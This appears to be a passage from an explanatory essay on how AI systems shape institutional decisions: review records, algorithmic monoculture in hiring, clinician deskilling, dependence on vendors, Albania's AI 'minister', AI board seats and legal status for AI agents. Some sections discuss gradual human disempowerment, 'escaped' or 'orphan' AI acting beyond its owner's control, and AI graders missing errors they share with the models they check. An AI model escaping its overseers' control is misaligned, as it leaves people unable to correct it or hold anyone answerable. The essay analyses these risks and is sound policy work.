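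The first three work best together. If the software missed a hospital letter, the council can add the letter to the file and run the same version again. A changed recommendation is good evidence that the omission mattered. The council can't run this test if the vendor has replaced that version and kept no copy. A language model can also give different answers to identical inputs, so the council has to store the original output and run the corrected file several times.

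If the log shows that the officer opened the file at 10:02 and signed at 10:03, her two paragraphs of reasons probably came from the software. The log could also show whether she wrote down her own view before she saw the recommendation. In *How AI could rewrite homelessness law*, Bains argues that councils should set out how they remain responsible when they use AI, so that they can't hide errors behind a "black box".

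Records of a single case can't show a pattern, though. An applicant might find nothing wrong with her own file even if the software rejects people like her twice as often as others. In *Mobley*, according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained contains no ages. An institution that never records applicants' age or race may be protecting their privacy, but it also makes discrimination much harder to prove. It could instead store this data separately from the scoring system and let only auditors use it.

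How long institutions keep the records matters just as much. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A homeless applicant in England normally has 21 days to ask for a review, so six months would usually be enough for her first challenge. But the proposed classes in *Mobley* cover six years of applications. Keeping medical files that long creates its own risks, so an institution could store the version, score and reasons for years and delete most of the documents sooner.

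### A say before the system arrives

People can use these records only after a decision has gone against them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), a memo by Anna Lenhart, proposes involving affected people earlier. The proposal is based on a programme at the US Food and Drug Administration, which began to take patients' experience seriously after AIDS activists demanded it. The agency recruits and trains patients to advise on matters such as how to design drug trials and which results to measure.

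Lenhart proposes that the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, include people with experience of benefits, housing or bail decisions when it chooses software for those decisions. NIST, the federal standards institute, would involve these people in writing standards, and Congress could add similar roles to new laws.

One reason to include the people a system affects is that engineers can't settle what counts as fair. Suppose a system checks two groups of 1,000 claimants for fraud, with 200 fraudulent claims in the first group and 100 in the second. In each group, it catches half the fraud, and half the people it flags are honest. By those two measures it treats the groups alike. But it flags 100 of the 800 honest people in the first group (12.5%) and 50 of the 900 in the second (about 5.6%). As long as the fraud rates differ, an imperfect system like this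 can't make all three measures equal. Somebody has to choose which one matters most, and honest people who have been investigated for fraud know the harm a false flag can do.

Lenhart acknowledges that officials in such programmes can invite people to speak and then ignore them. Requiring the agency to publish a written answer to each objection would make objections harder to ignore. The timing also helps, because a vendor that still wants the contract is more likely to agree to keep old versions, share test results for separate groups and accept a higher cap on its liability.

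## What happens when many institutions rely on the same systems

A successful appeal or a better contract corrects decisions at only one institution. A job applicant who gets one employer to fix a mistake may face the same mistake at another employer that uses the same software.

### One mistake at every employer

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 3 in 10,000. If they share one system that wrongly rejects the same people every time, the chance is 0.2, or 2,000 in 10,000. The average qualified applicant gets one wrongful rejection either way (5 × 0.2 = 1), but the shared system gives five each to 2,000 people and none to the other 8,000. An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find a 20% error rate at each in both cases.

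Researchers call the reliance of many institutions on the same system *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can harm the employers who share an algorithm, even when that algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

Suppose two employers hire one person each, in random order, and one outstanding candidate applies to both. Each employer's own staff would rank her first half the time, independently, and otherwise too low to hire. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. If both employers rely on staff, the probability that at least one ranks her first is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. If both use the algorithm, it is only 70%, because both get the same ranking. Yet each employer is more likely to hire her by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so neither has a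 reason to return to staff rankings.

The best evidence from real hiring concerns pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor trained its models on the game results of each client's current staff. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications, and employers probably rejected most of those without further review.

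Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. If every position had independently turned away 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 0.02%. That comparison is rough because some positions were stricter than others, but the observed rate was also higher than expected if each position had rejected applicants independently at its own rate. Bommasani and colleagues then looked at an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies probably used a mixture of people and different software, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

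Part of the explanation may be that the vendor reused a person's game results for 330 days, so somebody who played badly one afternoon took that result into every application during that time. Applying more widely helped. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, everyone passed at least 52. But in a simulation limited to jobs related to the ones people had actually applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The study did not measure who would have done the jobs well, so some of the 4% may have been unsuitable for all ten.

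### Whether different vendors would help

Buying from different vendors may not make errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Shared errors also make it less reliable to use a second model to check the first, which is a common practice. When one model in the study graded others, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

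*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These figures overstate how similar the models are, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. Some outcomes had probably also leaked into the models' training data.

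*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that the general difficulty is deciding how much agreement to expect. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their results were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). But if half the questions are easy, with a 95% chance of success for each model, and half are hard, with a 45% chance, the models would match on 70.5% without sharing any flaw. A person whose case every system gets wrong is equally badly off whether the cause is a shared flaw or a hard case, but the remedy differs. Changing vendors can remove a shared flaw but can't make a hard case easy.

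### Who loses when the number of places is fixed

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) challenges the idea that monoculture shuts more people out of work. Five employers with one job each will still hire five people if they all rank applicants identically, because once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the second will hire the next. The number of people without a job therefore stays the same, although monoculture changes who they are.

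Kim and colleagues' simulated job market showed some benefits when all employers used the same model. The people who were hired got jobs they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. People with little time to apply were also at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to find a job when employers ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

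Pooling pymetrics' results across positions hid racial disparities in some of them. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% from white people, which is within the 80% ratio that American regulators use. But Bommasani and colleagues found that about 11% of individual positions fell below that ratio for Black applicants by more than chance would explain, and that about a quarter of Black people's applications went to those positions.

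The argument about fixed places also doesn't apply to benefits or medical cover. If every council used the same software to assess homeless people, one flaw could exclude a vulnerable person wherever she applied, and nobody else would be housed as a result. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models disagree about individuals. A council might therefore reduce this risk with little loss of accuracy by using one such model for first decisions and another for reviews, provided it tested whether their errors differed.

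### Losing the skill to work without the system

A human reviewer is another safeguard against shared errors, but only if she can still do the work herself. The best-known evidence that AI erodes this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any *adenomas*, growths that can become cancerous.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without it in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000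 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular help from the AI made them less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

More than the software changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) treats this omission as important. Even with the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain this figure, because the doctors still had the help they had supposedly come to depend on.

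Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
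| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and for experienced doctors the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points. A letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), cites a Japanese study in which unaided detection kept improving over three years. It also raises the concern that, in the same data, doctors working without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those using it, perhaps because the AI drew attention to tiny growths.

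*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish study, so the loss is plausible but not established. If it is real, doing some work without AI may not be enough to prevent it, because the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their examinations that way. None of these studies tested people who had never learned to work unaided. An official who has only approved software's assessments has no earlier skill to fall back on, and that may be the greater risk over a career.

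### The cost of switching off

An institution can become unable in practice to stop using a system even if its staff remain skilled. Suppose 40 officials at a benefits agency each decide ten claims a day, or 400 in all. With software, ten officials can handle the same 400, and the agency doesn't replace the 30 who leave. Its files now hold scores and summaries instead of officials' notes. The legislature sees how quickly the agency decides claims and cuts the deadline from eight weeks to two.

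If a serious fault then appears, the agency can legally turn the software off. But its ten officials could decide only 100 claims a day by hand, so the backlog would grow by 300 a day. If hiring and training replacements took six months, or about 125 working days, 37,500 people would be waiting by the end. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agency has kept formal authority over whether to use the system but lost much of its real authority, though each step towards this was reasonable at the time. The vendor also gains bargaining power. If leaving would cost the agency £5 million, the vendor can raise its price by almost that much before leaving becomes worthwhile.

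Depending on a system is worse when other institutions use it too, because during an outage none of them has staff to lend. In May 2023, more than 60% of America's 100 largest companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used the hiring vendor HireVue. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a long HireVue outage could disrupt hiring at thousands of employers. They infer this from HireVue's number of clients and did not measure it.

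It is easiest to stop using a system early on. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months, found no improvement and stopped using it. By contrast, air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. An agency could test how easily it could stop using its software by working without it one day a month and counting the claims it decides. In the example, each day would delay about 300 claims, but the agency would learn what a shutdown involves before it needed one.

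### From dependent offices to a dependent society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in its abilities. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

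Competition pushes institutions to rely more on machines, because a company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Young people also have less reason to learn a skill that they expect machines to take over. Resistance in one area also meets pressure from another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect those workers. In the worst case, people can no longer secure even food and shelter, and can't reverse the change.

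The six steps of the argument have very different support.

| Step | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically | Strong historical evidence, including many failures |
| They do so partly because they depend on human work and cooperation | Historical research, though elections and courts are hard to separate from this |
| As they need people less, people lose influence over them | Examples from single schemes such as Robodebt, and a forecast for whole economies and states |
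| AI pursues harmful incentives more effectively than people do | Partial, since automation has greatly increased the scale of some harmful practices |
| Loss of influence in one area spreads to others | Familiar from corporate lobbying, and a forecast where AI is the cause |
| The losses add up to permanent disempowerment | Forecast |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario for assuming that AI will keep advancing while human institutions decay. The assumption is questionable because AI development depends on working power grids, courts and capital markets. A serious breakdown might stop the process before it became permanent, though the breakdown itself would be harmful.

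Hartzog and Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from one another. This harms civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press, which adapt because the people inside them learn from each other, question decisions and answer for the results. Hartzog and Silbey attribute these effects to how AI systems are designed, so they think an institution can suffer them even when the software works as intended and nobody misuses it.

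The manager who rejects red-rated applicants without reading their files cuts a decision short in this way. But the claim that AI is incompatible with such institutions by design goes beyond the evidence. The risk score in the American child protection trial seems to have helped social workers' team discussions, while Robodebt did great damage with simple arithmetic. How an institution uses a system seems to matter at least as much as the kind of system.

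### The reply that institutions can keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a similar view. In their 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI affects society when institutions deploy it, not when laboratories develop it. Between development and deployment, companies have to turn models into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change their rules and structures. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread and gives institutions and governments a chance to intervene. They expect the effects to be profound, comparable to those of electricity, but gradual. Faster progress in AI's abilities would not refute their argument, because it is about adoption.

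They also think that people can control AI without first working out how to give it the right values, since many limits on a system's power lie outside it, such as a cap on refunds or a password that can be revoked. Narayanan predicts that most human work will eventually consist of controlling AI. Their reply therefore depends on how well people do this work, and the experiments on human review give mixed results.

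The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. Slow adoption also doesn't undermine Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because their scenario is gradual. Slow change gives people more time to respond but fewer moments when the need to respond is obvious.

The disagreement is therefore about whether institutions intervene while it is still easy to do so. The record is mixed. Uber stopped the violations that the Dutch regulator found, and Zhou's hospital unit dropped a tool that didn't help, but Robodebt ran for years despite early legal warnings. The Australian government eventually stopped it because courts, journalists and voters still had influence over the government. Kulveit and colleagues predict that such influence will weaken as governments come to need people less, but no country has yet automated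 enough of its economy to test that prediction.

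## Titles and legal status for machines

Some governments and companies have given machine systems titles normally held by people with formal authority. A title can attract a lot of attention without changing who holds power, so the document that creates the role matters more than the announcement.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on Albania's public services website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister for public procurement. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Rama promised that tenders for public contracts would be "100% incorruptible".

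The appointing documents gave Diella no powers. On September 12, President Bajram Begaj issued a decree appointing Rama as prime minister. Article 2 made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry called Diella, as quoted in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The president's office said this article assigned a function to the prime minister, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* A second decree named 16 ministers and left Diella out. The Albanian Government's official cabinet list mentions Diella only in Rama's entry. When journalists asked whether the arrangement violated the constitution, Begaj did not call the role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported.

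According to DW, the constitution allows only natural persons to sit in the cabinet. Diella therefore can't vote there, and Rama answers for what it does. Fortune (2025) reports that parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140 seats while the opposition boycotted. Approving a programme doesn't create an office for a machine. The title still had a political effect. Artan Fuga, a communications professor, told DW that the opposition had ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

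In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella made decisions. Rama has since described a much larger role. At a press conference published by the Albanian Government, he said that a new procurement system would collect companies' data from more than 40 public registries, draft technical specifications, calculate budgets and evaluate bids. Experts had written 450 pages of specifications, but nobody had started building the system. Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026) reported in July that the first test was due in 2027 and that the government might start using it in 2028.

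Even then, Rama told another event that a commission would make the final decision on each tender, using information from Diella, and that anyone could review the process by hand. The commission would keep its formal authority but lose much of its real authority if it seldom examined the bids itself. Losing bidders could be a better check because they have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Rama seems to be counting on this. In November 2026 he announced that a second avatar, Gjoni, would soon join Diella, and said he hoped losing bidders would go through the process page by page, according to Gazeta Shqip's *“Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin*.

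People who configure bid-scoring software can be bribed to change how it ranks bids, even though the software itself can't take bribes. Suppose bid A scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, while bid B scores 70 and 85. If price counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 78 to 76. If somebody changes the weight to 50%, B wins by 77.5 to 75. The system calculates both results correctly, so an audit would find the manipulation only if the records showed who changed the weight and when.

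This risk is real in Albania, where prosecutors are investigating the agency that developed Diella. In December 2025 they took measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had charged the director and deputy but had not indicted anyone, and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The investigation was still open a month later, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

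The actor Anila Bisha says that officials used her face and voice for Diella's avatar without her consent. Diella can't be sued, so the government answers for it in court. Bisha sued the government, which denies misusing her likeness, as Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*.

### Seats on company boards

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that a system called SKAI would join its board as an independent voting member. The country's general law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons on a board. Unless a special rule for the fund overrides this, SKAI's vote has doubtful legal force.

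Doubt about whether a system's vote counts matters when a vote is close. On a hypothetical board of eight people and one system, if the people split four to four and the system votes in favor, the proposal passes 5 to 4 if the system's vote counts and is tied if it doesn't. Someone who wanted to get out of a large contract could then argue that the board never approved it. A board can avoid this by acting only when a majority of its human members agree and recording the system's view separately.

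The Abu Dhabi investment company IHC chose a safer arrangement in February 2024 by making a system called Aiden Insight a board observer. An observer can attend meetings and contribute information but has no vote, so the validity of the board's decisions doesn't depend on Aiden's status. Observers can still be influential. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. Legally, VITAL was only an observer, but one of the firm's partners later said that the directors had agreed not to make investments without its support, which amounted to a veto. The titles given to SKAI and Aiden don't reveal how often the human directors changed their minds after hearing from the system, which would be useful evidence of its influence.

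Company law elsewhere also bars machines from serving as directors. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, and Germany has the same rule for management boards. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director and lets other companies fill the remaining seats, but software is neither a human being nor a company.

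The rules don't stop human directors from following a system's advice, but a British director must exercise independent judgement and could breach that duty by approving whatever the software recommends. British law also recognises *shadow directors*, people whose instructions a board is accustomed to following even though they have no seat on it. A system can't be a shadow director because it isn't a person, but an owner who secretly controls its recommendations might be, and a court could then hold that owner responsible.

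### Five ways to treat a harmful system

Suppose a private company arranges home care for disabled people, and an AI agent manages the visits. The agent misreads a code and cancels the visits of 1,000 customers. Each spends £2,000 on replacement care before anyone corrects the mistake, so the total loss is £2 million. The law could treat the agent in at least five ways.

The first option is to give the system *no status*. This is the current position wherever the law has settled the question, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025). Any liability falls on the care company, the vendor or both.

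The second is a *registered identity*, a number in a public register that links a system to whoever operates it, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. The EU's AI Act will require vendors to register many high-risk systems. Registration gives the system no rights. But Alexander and colleagues use the similar term "legal identity" to mean the recognition of a human being as a person, which brings rights such as due process and freedom from slavery.

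A register has to specify what each number refers to. If 500 companies use the same model, a number for the model won't show which company's agent cancelled the visits. A separate number for every temporary copy could produce millions of entries that nobody checks. A number for each deployment, linked to the model version and the company using it, would identify the care company without registering every copy.

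The third choice is to give systems *legal duties without rights*. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to design AI agents as "legal actors" with duties to refuse unlawful instructions. If a manager told the care agent to drop customers whose contracts guaranteed their visits, it should refuse. But such a duty would do little about a misread code, because the agent wouldn't know it was acting unlawfully. A human or a company must also be answerable for breaches, since fining an agent that owns nothing has no effect.

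The fourth is a *company that a system directs in practice*. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that American law might already allow this through a limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners are called members. Someone forms an LLC, signs an operating agreement that commits it to follow a program's instructions, transfers assets to it and then withdraws as its only member. The LLC is still a legal person, but the program determines what it does. Withdrawing is risky because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Keeping a human member who never interferes would avoid this problem.

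Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, objected that such companies could help people evade responsibility and commit crimes. Brensing notes that laws requiring companies to disclose their real owners have partly addressed this concern. But the American law became much weaker in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted domestic companies.

The fifth choice is *limited personhood*, which would give the system itself a chosen set of legal capacities, such as owning property and being sued. According to Brensing, Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this a "flexible bundle of obligations". It need not include a right to vote or marry, and it doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious, just as companies are legal persons without being conscious.

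The table applies each choice to the cancelled visits, assuming that the customers have a valid claim.

| Choice | Who pays | Who can be ordered to stop | Who must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No status | The care company or the vendor | The care company | The care company, with the vendor's records |
| Registered identity | The same, with the register helping customers find them | The registered operator | The registered operator |
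| Duties without rights | The care company or the vendor | The care company | Both, including why the agent didn't refuse |
| Company directed by a system | That company, up to the value of its assets | That company, through whoever controls its servers and accounts | Its human officers, if it has any |
| Limited personhood | The agent's own fund or insurer, up to a limit | The agent, through whoever controls its servers | A human representative, if the law requires one |

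A court order against the agent would work only if the agent obeyed it or somebody could switch it off. If a human controls the servers, the court could order that human to act, and the agent would not need to be a legal person. The agent could write an explanation of its mistake, but the explanation might be wrong, so the customers would still need the logs and someone with a duty to produce them.

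### The argument from responsibility gaps

The main argument for limited personhood is that autonomous systems can cause harm for which nobody else is properly responsible. Liability often depends on whether someone was careless, which depends on what they could foresee and control. Brensing argues that the less predictable a system is, and the harder its decisions are to reconstruct, the weaker the case for blaming its developer or user. The law can still name a responsible human, but this is a formality once that human has no actual control. If the system had its own assets and liability, the victim could sue it.

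The care company's mistake is a weak example of such a gap, because the company chose to let the agent cancel visits without checking. Leibo and colleagues describe two harder cases, an "escaped" AI that acts beyond its owner's control and an "orphan" AI that continues to operate after its owner has disappeared. If the care company closed but its agent went on taking payments and cancelling visits through accounts that nobody supervised, its customers would have nobody to sue.

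Even then, personhood isn't the only remedy. Alexander and colleagues describe *in rem* jurisdiction, in which a court takes control of property whose owner is unknown or absent. One such case was *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), and it didn't make the casks legal persons. A court could similarly seize the orphaned agent's bank account and distribute the money. Software is harder to seize than wine because copies may run in several countries, but legal personhood wouldn't help a court find them.

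The law can also impose *strict liability*, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of carelessness, as it does for the owners of some animals. Another option is to require insurance. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate people the car injures while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This lets victims receive compensation without showing which engineer made the mistake, and without the law having to treat the car as a legal person.

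Brensing proposes that an AI system work through an operating company with a defined purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. The humans could reverse the arrangement, and the holding company would bear the ultimate liability, which makes the proposal more careful than simply making an agent liable. Brensing is developing a pilot with EU limited companies.

If the holding company can pay the full £2 million, the customers are well protected, but by the company and its human owners, not by the agent's status. If it can't, they face the same shortfall as customers of any underfunded company. The structure may have other advantages, such as keeping the agent's contracts and money separate from the rest of the business. Brensing also hopes it will prepare institutions for much more autonomous systems, where cooperation might work better than control. That is a reason to run small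 trials, but it doesn't show that present victims need AI systems to become persons.

### Empty accounts and protected owners

A legal person with no money can lose a lawsuit without compensating anyone. If the care agent had £100,000 of its own, each of its 1,000 customers would recover £100 of the £2,000 they had lost. Brensing quotes Hadfield and Koh's view that personhood would require agents to have assets that a court could seize.

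Owners could also use the agent's legal status to protect themselves. Suppose an agent earns its owner £200,000 a year but has a 20% chance each year of causing £2 million of harm. The expected harm is £400,000 a year, so an owner liable for all of it would lose £200,000 a year on average and have good reason to stop. If only the agent is liable, and the owner has put £100,000 into its account, the owner's expected loss from lawsuits is £20,000 a year. The owner gains £180,000 a year on average from an activity that does more harm than good.

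Ordinary companies can create the same problem, since their shareholders usually don't pay the company's debts. But companies have human directors with legal duties, and courts can disqualify them or sometimes hold them personally liable. If lawmakers granted personhood to an agent without replacing these safeguards, they would give owners an easier way to avoid liability. Requiring £2 million of insurance would solve much of the problem, but lawmakers could already require the care company to buy the same policy.

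Software agents are also harder to identify than companies. A company has a single entry in a register and a single set of accounts, but the boundaries of an agent depend on how its operator runs it. If a court orders an agent to pay, its owner might delete it and start an identical copy with a new account. But if every copy counts as the same legal person, a mistake at one care company could use up money needed to compensate another company's customers.

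### Whether status would lead to rights

Critics also fear that limited personhood wouldn't stay limited. Alexander and colleagues offer some reassurance by distinguishing corporate persons, which law creates and can abolish, from human beings, whom law recognises and whose basic rights don't depend on registration. On this view, letting an agent own a bank account doesn't give it a right to life, just as incorporating a company doesn't give the company one.

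Giving AI systems legal status could lead to wider rights, as it has for companies. The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' property, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects their political spending as speech. Courts reached these results partly because people act through companies. An AI system's owners could make the same argument, perhaps to stop a regulator from inspecting or deleting it. A statute that listed the system's legal capacities and ruled out all others would reduce this risk, though it couldn't bind a constitutional court.

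Alexander and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake. They argue that classifying some advanced future systems as objects could make the law incoherent if people came to treat them as companions and wanted to marry them or leave them an inheritance. The law would then need a reason to keep treating such full participants in social life as property. Their argument concerns future systems and the consistency of the law as a whole, so it provides little reason to make today's procurement software or care agents legal persons.

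### Europe's "electronic persons" and American bans

The best-known official proposal for giving machines legal status came from the European Parliament in February 2017. In a resolution on robots, it asked the European Commission to consider several ways to handle the damage they cause, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a registration number linking each robot to its fund. The last option was to eventually make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for any damage they cause.

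In April 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields published an open letter against giving robots legal personality. They argued that the idea rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. They also argued that a status modelled on human beings would bring human rights with it, while one modelled on companies would need humans behind the robot to represent and direct it. Defenders replied that they had meant something like corporate status and had never proposed human rights for robots. This answers the objection about human rights but not the one about needing humans behind the robot. The Commission didn't adopt the idea, and in October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need it. The 2017 resolution's lesser-known suggestions, insurance and registration, don't depend on legal personality.

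Idaho passed the first American ban on AI personhood, which also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota and Utah have passed similar laws. These bans prevent an owner from arguing in those states that the care agent is the only person liable, but they don't on their own determine whether the care company or the vendor must pay.

A ban of this kind also leaves the fourth choice open. An LLC that follows a program's instructions is a legal person because it is an LLC, so denying personhood to the program does not affect the company's status. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from serving as company directors or officers. Even under that rule, a human manager could sign whatever the program recommended.

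### Treating AI as a fourth societal actor

Social theorists often describe society in terms of three actors, the state, the market and civil society (charities, unions and other voluntary groups). One proposal is to treat AI as a fourth. This is best understood as a claim about function. AI systems now summarise evidence, rank people and coordinate their choices, so an account of who influences a decision is incomplete without them. The claim does not require a system to own property or appear in court.

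The idea is useful for deciding what to study. An investigator looking into rising rents, for example, would examine software like RealPage's as well as landlords and tenants. She could measure the software's influence without asking whether it was a person, then use ordinary law to decide whether the landlords or the vendor had done anything wrong.

Calling machine systems a "fourth actor" can mislead because the word "actor" suggests a group with interests of its own. A landlord's pricing software and a hospital's cancer detector have no common aim, and each belongs to an organisation that already counts as part of the state, the market or civil society. If an agency attributed a refusal to a fourth actor, a claimant might not realise that the agency had chosen the system and could switch it off. An official account of the decision should therefore describe what the system did and name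 the organisation that used it.
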